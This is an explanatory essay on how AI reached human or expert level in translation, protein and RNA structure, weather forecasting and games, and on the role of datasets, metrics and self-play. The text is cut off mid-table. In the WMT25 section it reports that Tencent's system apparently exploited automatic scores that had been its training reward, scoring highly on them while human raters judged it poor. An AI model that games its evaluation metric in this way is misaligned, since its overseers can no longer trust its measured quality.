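In September 2016, Google replaced its phrase-based translator with a neural network trained on internal collections of sentences paired with their translations. These collections were a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public ones. People rated translations of isolated sentences from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Across several major language pairs, the new system made about 60% fewer errors.

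Microsoft claimed parity with human translators for Chinese-to-English news in March 2018. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations, and its raters scored one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed some of the same translations to professional translators. When the translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A reader who sees one sentence at a time can't tell that a name has changed spelling between paragraphs, or that "it" refers to the wrong thing.

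Antonio Toral and colleagues found another flaw in the same test. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, which made them simpler and easier to translate back.

### Languages with a little data and languages with a lot

Researchers can partly test the labelled-data version within translation, because the same systems work across languages with very different amounts of parallel text. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that allows this comparison. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report that professional translators marked errors in whole documents and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The organisers fixed both earlier flaws by using texts originally written in the source language and showing them in context. They also deliberately picked difficult texts.

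The amounts of parallel text in the table are rough orders of magnitude. Agreement is the correlation between raters who scored the same passages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| From English to | Parallel text | Human translator | Best AI | AI lead | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Tens of millions of pairs or more | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | Tens of millions or more | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 | 0.23 |
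| Japanese | Tens of millions | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 | 0.28 |
| Estonian | Millions | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | Millions | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | Little | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 | 0.85 |
| Maasai | Very little | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 | 0.17 |

The ordering from Russian down to Icelandic is what the rule predicts, and the pattern is clearer when one model does all the translating. Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 86.9 in Chinese, above the human translator, and 47.8 in Icelandic, 40 points below the human translator.

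Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, is an exception to the pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the human translator despite having hardly any parallel text to learn from. Most likely, the model applied what it had learned from Hindi, a close relative with far more text. Icelandic has no similarly close relative with so much text. The Maasai row is almost uninformative because the raters gave every translation, including the human one, very low scores and barely agreed with each other.

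The human translations are also an unreliable benchmark. In Russian, the hired translator ranked below nine systems, which may reflect only that translator's ability. Kocmi and colleagues note that the translators were professionals but that nobody checked their work as thoroughly as a sworn or published translation. Human translations were in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included them, while Gemini was in the top group in 14 of 16.

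Meta's NLLB, a 2022 system trained on paired sentences in about 200 languages, is the natural comparison for translation learned from labelled data. It scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri and 24.1 in Icelandic, against Gemini's 94.9 and 77.6. Training data doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gemini is newer and much larger, and it can use a whole document where NLLB works on single sentences. But general language models, which learn mainly from text in one language at a time, had clearly become the better translators, even for languages with little paired text.

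Language models do not learn to translate entirely without parallel text, though. Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google searched the training text of PaLM, a language model from 2022, and found more than 30 million translated pairs that had been included by accident from bilingual web pages. Removing them made the model's translations worse, but the effect was smaller for larger models.

In the 2025 contest, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every language pair but one. It led on those scores in Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 there, against 78.5 for the human translator. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the automatic scores were misleading because the system's training had used such scores as the reward. The system was still good in other languages, and it was the best of the smaller, openly available entries.

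WMT (2026) made parity with human translators harder to measure in its next contest by dropping the human translation for many language pairs. For the other pairs, WMT says that people made the translation by correcting machine output or that software selected it. The contest also added languages with very little text, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and promised human ratings for all but obviously broken systems. *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a page on the benchmark-collecting site LLM Reference, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an average rank of 4.8 in the human ratings, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-MT-Lumen at 6.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 8.6.

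*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports results from FACET, a language model that judges translations. Among the 2026 entries, translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Either correcting a draft produces better work, or FACET marks down translations that depart from the structure of the original. There were no human ratings to show which explanation is right.

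Language models now do much of the judging in machine translation. The Canadian company Cohere scored its translation model *North Small Translate* (2026) with GPT-5.6 Sol because older automatic metrics no longer tracked human opinion well. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, built the judging into the translator itself. Their language model drafts many versions of each passage, and other models compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best one. Translation had a metric in 2016, but researchers had to replace their metrics more than once as translation systems improved.

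### Why a shared score speeds up a field

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho offers a social explanation for why datasets and metrics come before success. He attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to researchers sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public leaderboards with an agreed score. A team can then reproduce a rival's result within minutes and start improving it.

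Donoho argues that a field slows down when it lacks any one of shared data, shared code and a contest with a common score. Many sciences share data and code but have no contest in which everyone tries to improve the same score. The $1 million Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings had data and a contest, but the teams didn't have to publish their code. In clinical medicine, research groups often publish methods and results based on patient records that outsiders can't see.

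WMT's 2026 organisers let entrants download the suggested training text with a few commands. They also point newcomers to the previous year's openly published systems and to a tutorial on adapting the best of them. Anyone entering the category for smaller models must release their own model.

Donoho also claims that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same habits would have driven some other method to similar results. This can't be tested, but the 2011 speech result counts somewhat against it, since that field had used shared recordings and regular scored evaluations for years and still improved sharply when researchers changed the method. His argument does help explain the forecasting rule. A public dataset with a score attracts researchers, so a forecaster who looks for one is partly measuring how many people are about to work on the problem.

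### The 2016 entry and what followed

A forecaster applying the rule at the start of 2016 would have predicted that AI would master images, speech and translation. The prediction had already come true for images, as measured by tests.

| | Images | Speech | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | 1.28 million labelled photographs | About 2,000 hours of transcribed calls | Tens of millions of sentence pairs in major languages |
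| Metric | Error in five guesses | Word error rate | BLEU |
| Test level | 2015 | 2017, on Switchboard | 2018 for sentences, 2025 at the latest for documents, in major languages |
| Expert level | No matching profession | Partial | Partial, by 2025 |
| Routine use | By 2015, in photo search | By 2011, in phone assistants | By 2006, on the web |
| Lag from an early corpus to test level | 11 years (Caltech-101, 2004) | 25 years (Switchboard, 1992) | About 30 years (Canadian parliament, late 1980s) |
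| Lag from the data finally used | About 6 years (ImageNet, 2009) | About 13 years (Fisher, mid-2000s) | 2 years (United Nations corpus, 2016) |

The translation lags end at the 2018 sentence result. The two-year lag becomes eight years if counted from an earlier United Nations collection, available since 2010. Google's row in the 2016 essay has the same problem of an earlier dataset. None of the other lags is close to the essay's average of under three years. The rule identified the right domains, and two of the three reached test level within about two years of the forecast, but the age of the datasets would not have predicted the timing.

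People routinely used speech recognition and machine translation well before the systems reached human level on tests, because a free, instant rough version is useful even to those who would never have hired a professional. The effect on translators has been gradual. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023 and found that employment of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translation jobs. Places that took up the tool quickly may differ in other ways, so the figure is uncertain. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income.

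Translators' work has shifted from writing translations to correcting them. The contest's organisers once paid professionals to translate each test text from scratch, as the standard for machines to meet. In 2026 they encouraged the translators to start from a machine's draft.

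## Scientific prediction: proteins, RNA and weather

Image and speech recognition relied on labels that almost anyone could produce, by naming a cat in a photograph or typing out a telephone call. In structural biology, a laboratory can spend years producing a single label. Predictions of protein structure, RNA structure and weather all have strict numerical scores but very different amounts of data, so they are useful to compare.

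### Proteins

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from the gene, but to find the shape they have to fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein or image frozen copies of it with an electron microscope. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held roughly 3,000 in 1994 and 115,000 at the start of 2016. Each entry is a labelled example, with the amino acid sequence as the input and the positions of the atoms as the label. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of distinct proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

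Every two years, CASP's organisers collect structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet released. They publish only the sequences, then score the entries against the experimental answers. Nobody can train on the test, which was a weakness of the telephone-speech benchmark. The usual score is GDT:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *d* ångströms of their true positions, after the scorer aligns the prediction with the real structure as closely as possible. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If 40% of a chain is within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of it within 8, the GDT is 75. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, has said that a score of about 90 is informally considered comparable with experimental results.

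On the hardest proteins, which resemble nothing in the archive, the best team's median GDT was about 40 or lower until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to a little under 60 at CASP13 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all targets. CASP also ranks teams by the sum of their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold totaled 52.8 on the hardest targets in 2018, and the runner-up totaled 36.6. Across all targets in 2020, AlphaFold 2 totaled 244.0 and the second-place team 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

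In CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. This measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of each chain. CASP14 scored only 87 pieces of protein, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 newer chains with no close match in its training data. The median error there was higher, at 1.46 ångströms, partly because this test used whole chains, whose separate parts also have to be positioned correctly relative to each other.

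### What AlphaFold 2 added to the labels

AlphaFold 2 also learned from evidence of how proteins evolved. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even as their sequences change. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one mutates into a bulkier kind, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. According to *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, researchers had turned to such clues by about 2010, as it became clear that calculating shapes from physics alone would not be enough.

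For each protein, AlphaFold 2 searches databases of known sequences, one of which covers more than 2 billion, and aligns the related sequences it finds. The structures of these sequences don't need to be known. Accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases that include sequences sampled from soil and sea water, the mean GDT at CASP14 fell by 6.1 points. The scores for most targets hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 20 points.

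The designers also built geometry into the network. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates the entries in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. Without such constraints, a network can produce a table of distances that no real object could have. The part that places the atoms treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn. Its calculations don't depend on how the whole protein is rotated, so it doesn't have to learn the same shape from every angle.

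Finally, AlphaFold 2 trained on its own predictions. Jumper and colleagues first trained a version mainly on the archive and used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences without experimental structures. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the high-confidence predictions and 25% from the archive. The new network was given cropped proteins and fewer related sequences, so it had to reproduce the earlier predictions from less information. This improved accuracy considerably, but the design already performed well with the archive's labels alone.

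The growth of the archive doesn't explain why success came in 2020. The archive roughly tripled in size between 2006 and 2016, the decade of little progress at CASP that Hassabis described. The labels also changed little between the two AlphaFolds, since the first competed in mid-2018 and the second learned only from structures released by 30 April of that year. Better design, more computing and larger sequence databases must account for nearly all of the jump in score from under 60 to 87.

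Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later retrained an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2 on about 1,000 protein chains, under 1% of the usual training set. It was roughly as accurate as the first AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank had that many distinct chains by the late 1990s, but the sequence databases and computers of the time were far too small for training such a model.

### RNA as a comparison

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleotides. Cells use it to carry genetic instructions, but many RNAs also fold up and do chemical work, much as proteins do. RNA-Puzzles, a blind contest for predicting their shapes, has run since 2010 and partnered with CASP in 2022, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*. The scores are the same type as for proteins, but the data is much scarcer. In late 2023, fewer than 1% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank were of RNA alone.

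*Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (Das, Kretsch and colleagues, 2023) covers the 2022 round, in which 42 groups attempted 12 targets. Most of the groups had tried deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but none of the top four used it. The best fully automatic entries came eighth and ninth, with total scores less than a third of those of the top two teams. The expert teams' advantage may not carry over to natural RNA, because engineers had designed four of the targets. Das and colleagues suggest that the leading teams recognised what the engineers had intended.

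CASP16, in 2024, was larger, with 65 groups and 42 targets that included DNA and complexes with proteins. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, report that human experts again took the top places. They scored entries partly by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.45 indicates that two molecules share the same overall fold. Groups got the fold right for 21 of the 36 single molecules, and 19 of those 21 already had a similar structure in the archive. Deep learning dominated most other areas of the contest, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

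AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024 to handle RNA and DNA as well as proteins, finished behind 12 groups on single molecules, but by then the experts were using it too. According to *Vfold Modeling of RNA Targets in CASP16*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the winning team built its models from physics and known fragments and compared them with AlphaFold 3's. Other leading groups used AlphaFold 3 to generate many candidate shapes, then chose among them by hand.

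To measure progress between contests, Kretsch and colleagues compared the best prediction for each target with the most similar structure already in the archive. In earlier contests, leaving out the artificial shapes, predictions beat that structure by an average of 0.027 in TM-score. The margin was 0.060 in CASP16, but the increase could easily be chance. Automatic entries improved more clearly, from an average of 0.067 below the most similar archived structure before 2024 to 0.022 above it in CASP16.

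In 2025 Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, hosted a contest in which more than 1,700 teams competed to predict 43 unreleased RNA structures. The top three automated programs matched the expert winners of CASP16 to within statistical error, according to *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*. The first-placed program used similar known structures and no deep learning. A newer deep-learning method, RNAbpFlow, does well when evolutionary data is scarce but still trails on larger RNAs, according to Virginia Tech's *Computer scientists develop a new AI tool that rivals AlphaFold 3* (2026). In a 2026 talk on RNA-Puzzles, Miao showed a slide that read "AF3 is not much better".

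### Too little data, or a harder molecule?

RNA is floppier than most proteins, and many RNAs may have no single shape for a program to predict, but any limit this puts on scores is well above what predictions now achieve. Kretsch and colleagues compared RNA structures that two laboratories had solved independently. Where the images were reasonably sharp, the two structures agreed with a TM-score of 0.8 to 1.0. A perfect predictor could therefore score at least 0.8 on such molecules, yet no entry reached 0.8 on a natural RNA unlike any known one.

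Some of the evidence links prediction accuracy directly to data. CASP16 included several RNAs from one family, ROOL, with no known relatives in the structure archive. Predictors had the same published research on all of them, but a standard search found a much richer set of related sequences for one (an effective count of 281) than for another (16). The best TM-scores were 0.376 and 0.284, respectively. More evolutionary data helped, but not enough to get the fold right. Groups got the overall fold right for another RNA, OLE, which also had no similar structure to copy but had a rich set of related sequences.

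The two explanations overlap, however, because RNA data are scarce partly due to the molecule's physical properties. *Accurate RNA 3D structure prediction using a language model-based deep learning approach* (2022) reports that RNA often takes several shapes, which makes its electron microscopy images hard to sort and average. RNA's four-letter alphabet also gives researchers fewer clues per position than proteins' 20 amino acids do when they compare related sequences.

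A third reason RNA isn't a perfect control is that fewer people work on it. RNA-Puzzles had around ten regular participants for most of its history, while CASP14 drew 146 entries for proteins. Still, scarce data seems to account for the largest part of the gap, since predictions are good where the archive has a similar structure and mostly poor where it doesn't.

### Weather

AI models for weather forecasting had to compete with a strong existing method. Agencies measure the current state of the atmosphere, then use a supercomputer to solve the equations for air motion, heat and moisture. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and can then produce a forecast in minutes or less.

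The main archive is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF ran a modern physics-based model over decades of old measurements, continually correcting it to fit them. This produced an hourly estimate of the whole atmosphere since 1940, with grid points about 31 kilometres apart. Nobody has to label the data, because a six-hour forecast can be checked against the archive's entry for six hours later. Where no ship or balloon measured the wind, the archive holds the physics model's estimate, so AI weather models learned partly from simulated weather.

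In 2020 Stephan Rasp and colleagues turned ERA5 into a benchmark, WeatherBench, with a shared download and a fixed metric:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(f_i - t_i)^2}$$

For each of *N* grid squares, $f_i$ is the forecast, $t_i$ is the ERA5 value, and $a_i$ weights the square by its area, since squares on a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. The first neural networks had about four times the error of ECMWF's operational model on a standard measure of air pressure three days ahead.

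That gap closed in under three years. In November 2022 Huawei released Pangu-Weather, which was trained on 39 years of ERA5 data and beat ECMWF's best single forecast on the variables its developers tested. DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later and was more accurate than ECMWF's forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

These scores hid a weakness with violent storms. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to pass directly over a town, bringing winds of 100 knots, or far enough away to bring only 20. A forecast of 60 knots has an expected squared error of 1,600, while a forecast of 100 knots has 3,200. Training on squared error therefore favours the 60-knot forecast, even though it is certain to be wrong. ERA5's grid adds to the problem because its squares are too wide to capture the strongest winds near a hurricane's centre. *Improving tropical cyclone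 intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes remarkable progress in forecasting the paths of storms, but a persistent tendency to underestimate their strength.

Training choices affect the size of this error. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, the version closest to the operational one predicted storm paths better than the physics model but storm strength much worse. ECMWF had trained that version on rollouts, in which the model predicts several steps in a row from its own output. A version trained without rollouts kept most of the improvement on paths and predicted strength about as well as the physics model, or better beyond 36 hours.

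### DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind (2025) put a hurricane model online in June 2025. It changed both the training objective and the data. The objective, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole set of possible forecasts:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

*X* and *X′* are random draws from the forecast scenarios, *y* is what happened, and a lower score is better. For the town above, a set of scenarios split evenly between 100 and 20 knots scores 40 − 20 = 20 whichever wind speed occurs. A confident forecast of 60 knots scores 40, so the model now does better by describing both possibilities than by averaging them.

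For its cyclone model, DeepMind combined nearly 20 terabytes of global weather records with a database of almost 5,000 past storms compiled by experts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, reports that the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind equates this gain with about a decade of ordinary progress. The model uses grid cells about 28 kilometres wide, which specialists had thought much too coarse for predicting a storm's strength. DeepMind's researchers don't fully understand why it works.

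The National Hurricane Center, which issues the official American forecasts, first used AI models in its operations in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measured each model's skill by how far it reduced the error of a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's error and $e_b$ is the baseline's. For storm paths, the baseline uses only a storm's recent movement and the typical behavior of past storms. The official Atlantic forecast had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles at 48 hours and a skill of 72%, which implies a baseline error of about 190 nautical miles.

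In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasts of storm strength in the Atlantic were best at 12 and 96 hours and about level with DeepMind's at other times. In the eastern Pacific, specialised regional models predicted strength better than DeepMind's model beyond 48 hours. The National Hurricane Center rated DeepMind's path forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica that October, as level with or slightly better than its own.

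The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, so these results aren't a test of people against a machine. The assessment isn't fully independent either, because Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). But the centre applies the same verification procedure to every model.

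DeepMind's model kept its lead on storm paths in 2026, and by early September it was ahead of the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. When Hurricane Isaias approached the American coast in October, the conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana, but DeepMind's correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model did worse than the centre's blended forecast on the storm's strength. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer and another of the scientists behind the *Nature* paper, rejects the idea that AI will replace forecasters. He argues that people are still needed to weigh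 the models against each other and explain the risk.

### The 2016 entry and the arrival dates

For proteins and weather, AI was compared with experiments or physics-based models more than with people, so test level here means matching those experiments or models.

| | Protein structure | RNA structure | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | About 115,000 structures | Roughly 1,000 structures of RNA alone | Reanalyses covering several decades, but not yet ERA5 |
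| Metric at the start of 2016 | GDT, at CASP | Distance and base-pairing errors, at RNA-Puzzles | Agencies' standard error scores |
| Forecast under the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test level | 2020 | Not reached | 2022 |
| Expert level | 2020, for most single proteins | Not reached | 2025 for hurricane paths, partial for strength |
| Routine use | 2021 | Only as an aid to experts | 2025 |
| Lag from dataset | 49 years (archive opened in 1971) | None yet | About 4 years (ERA5 from 1979 onwards, released by 2019) |
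| Lag from benchmark | 26 years (CASP, 1994) | 16 years so far (RNA-Puzzles, 2010) | Under 3 years (WeatherBench, 2020) |

The rule was therefore right about all three fields, predicting success for proteins and weather but not for RNA. Only weather had a short lag between data and success, and even that depends on the starting point, because American scientists published an earlier global reanalysis in 1996, 26 years before Pangu-Weather. A strict forecaster in 2016 might also have rejected weather because it had no shared machine-learning benchmark. The RNA prediction depends on what counts as a large dataset, which the rule does not define.

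The rule's correct prediction for proteins covers only their shape, and predicting shape is just one early step in making a drug. Hassabis says more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold, and he started a company, Isomorphic Labs, to cut drug discovery from years to months. The Protein Data Bank could not have supported a forecast about drug discovery, because a drug must also reach the right tissue, avoid poisoning the patient and change the course of the disease. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. Success is measured by trial results, which take years and cost many millions of dollars for each example. In 2016 no large dataset linked molecules to outcomes in patients, so the rule would have predicted that AI would master protein structure but not drug discovery.

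## Games: a scoring rule without a dataset

A computer can play a game of Go against itself in a minute or two, and the rules determine who won. Games are therefore the cleanest test of whether AI needs a labelled dataset or can learn with only a measurable goal and somewhere to practise.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games, compared with 10^123 for chess. Chess programs combined fast search with hand-written rules of thumb, such as a value for each piece. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions.

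### AlphaGo and its human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo began with labelled data. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. The label for each position was the move the player made. After three weeks, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. It then played against older versions of itself for a day, after which it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves.

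The human games were not enough to teach AlphaGo to judge who was winning. A network trained on them memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. All the positions in a game share one winner, so 29.4 million positions supplied only 160,000 outcomes. The team then had AlphaGo play more than 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The version of AlphaGo that learned from people therefore generated nearly 190 times as many games as it took from them. The human games were a large dataset for choosing moves but a small one for judging positions, so a rule based only on dataset size is hard to apply to them.

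In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, though Fan won two of the five faster, informal games. Specialists had thought such a victory was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Hassabis later credited AlphaGo's mastery to playing against itself, but that only partly explains the strength of these early versions.

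### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a five-step training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

1. A network takes the board as input and outputs a probability *p* for every legal move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
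2. A search improves on this first guess by exploring 1,600 lines of play from the current position. It gives most attention to moves that the network likes or that have turned out well so far.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search visited most, and does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
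4. Every position in the game now has two labels: the share of visits that the search gave each move, *π*, and the result, *z*. The network trains on both.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next 25,000 training games.

In step 2, the search follows the move with the highest total of *Q*, the average value of the positions found beyond it, and a bonus *U*:

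$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N_b}}{1+N}$$

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum counts the tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the search has made 36 tries. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 24 tries gets a bonus of 0.12*c*, while one with a probability of 0.2 and 4 tries gets 0.24*c*. The search therefore returns to the less-tried move unless that move's results so far have been clearly worse.

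The training objective in step 4, leaving out a small penalty on large weights, is:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times, so *π* is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The network estimates the value at 0.2, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the second is about 1.13. Training lowers both by shifting probability towards the second move and raising the value estimate.

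The loop works because searching ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 with search. Each round of training gives the network some of the benefit of search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

The rules replace both the dataset and its labellers. They determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the board, and who won. Under the scoring that people use in Go, the result is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders, so DeepMind trained its program with a stricter, computer-friendly version of the rules.

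### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on human games, which is the most relevant experiment for the labelled-data version of the rule. This network was better than the self-taught one at predicting professionals' moves, and it was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Training on human games eventually held the system back, because a network trained to copy people is not rewarded for finding better moves than theirs.

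After a second run of 40 days, the program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used almost the same method but started from human games and some hand-made features. Because the two programs differed in more than their use of human games, the match is weaker evidence than the experiment with the same network.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The results below come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

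| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

Chess programmers objected to the settings Stockfish had played on. In the 2018 version of the paper, Stockfish played on stronger settings, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The short training times are also a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were playing the training games, at about 1,360 games a second for chess.

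AlphaZero's search needed the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules in the search with a learned model. One network turns the board into a set of numbers, another predicts how a move changes those numbers, and a third uses them to predict the best next move and the likely winner. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers.

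MuZero still depended on the rules, because the real game supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result. It also needed 20 billion frames of practice per game to set its Atari record, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method would help in robotics, industrial control and digital assistants, where no perfect simulator exists. MuZero can plan without a simulator, but a robot using the method would still need a source of experience to learn from.

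### Poker without human hands

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a good player has to bluff some of the time, so often no single move is best. Programs mastered the two-player game with a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program works out how much better each alternative would have done, adds up these "regrets" over many practice hands, and chooses each action in proportion to its total. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chose rock against paper lost a point, but would have drawn with paper and won with scissors. The regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so next time the player picks paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. If two such players play many rounds, each one's average strategy approaches playing each option a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

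Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used this approach to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. DeepStack, which had beaten professionals in late 2016, learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations that its own software had solved. Neither learned from records of human games, which would have made a poor labelled dataset because they usually leave out the cards of players who folded.

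### StarCraft II and its human replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what is near their own units. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of playing against other versions of itself, it ranked above 99.8%.

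The team used a simplified setup, with one map and one pairing of armies, to test how much the human games mattered. The game's own "very easy" opponent scored 418 on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
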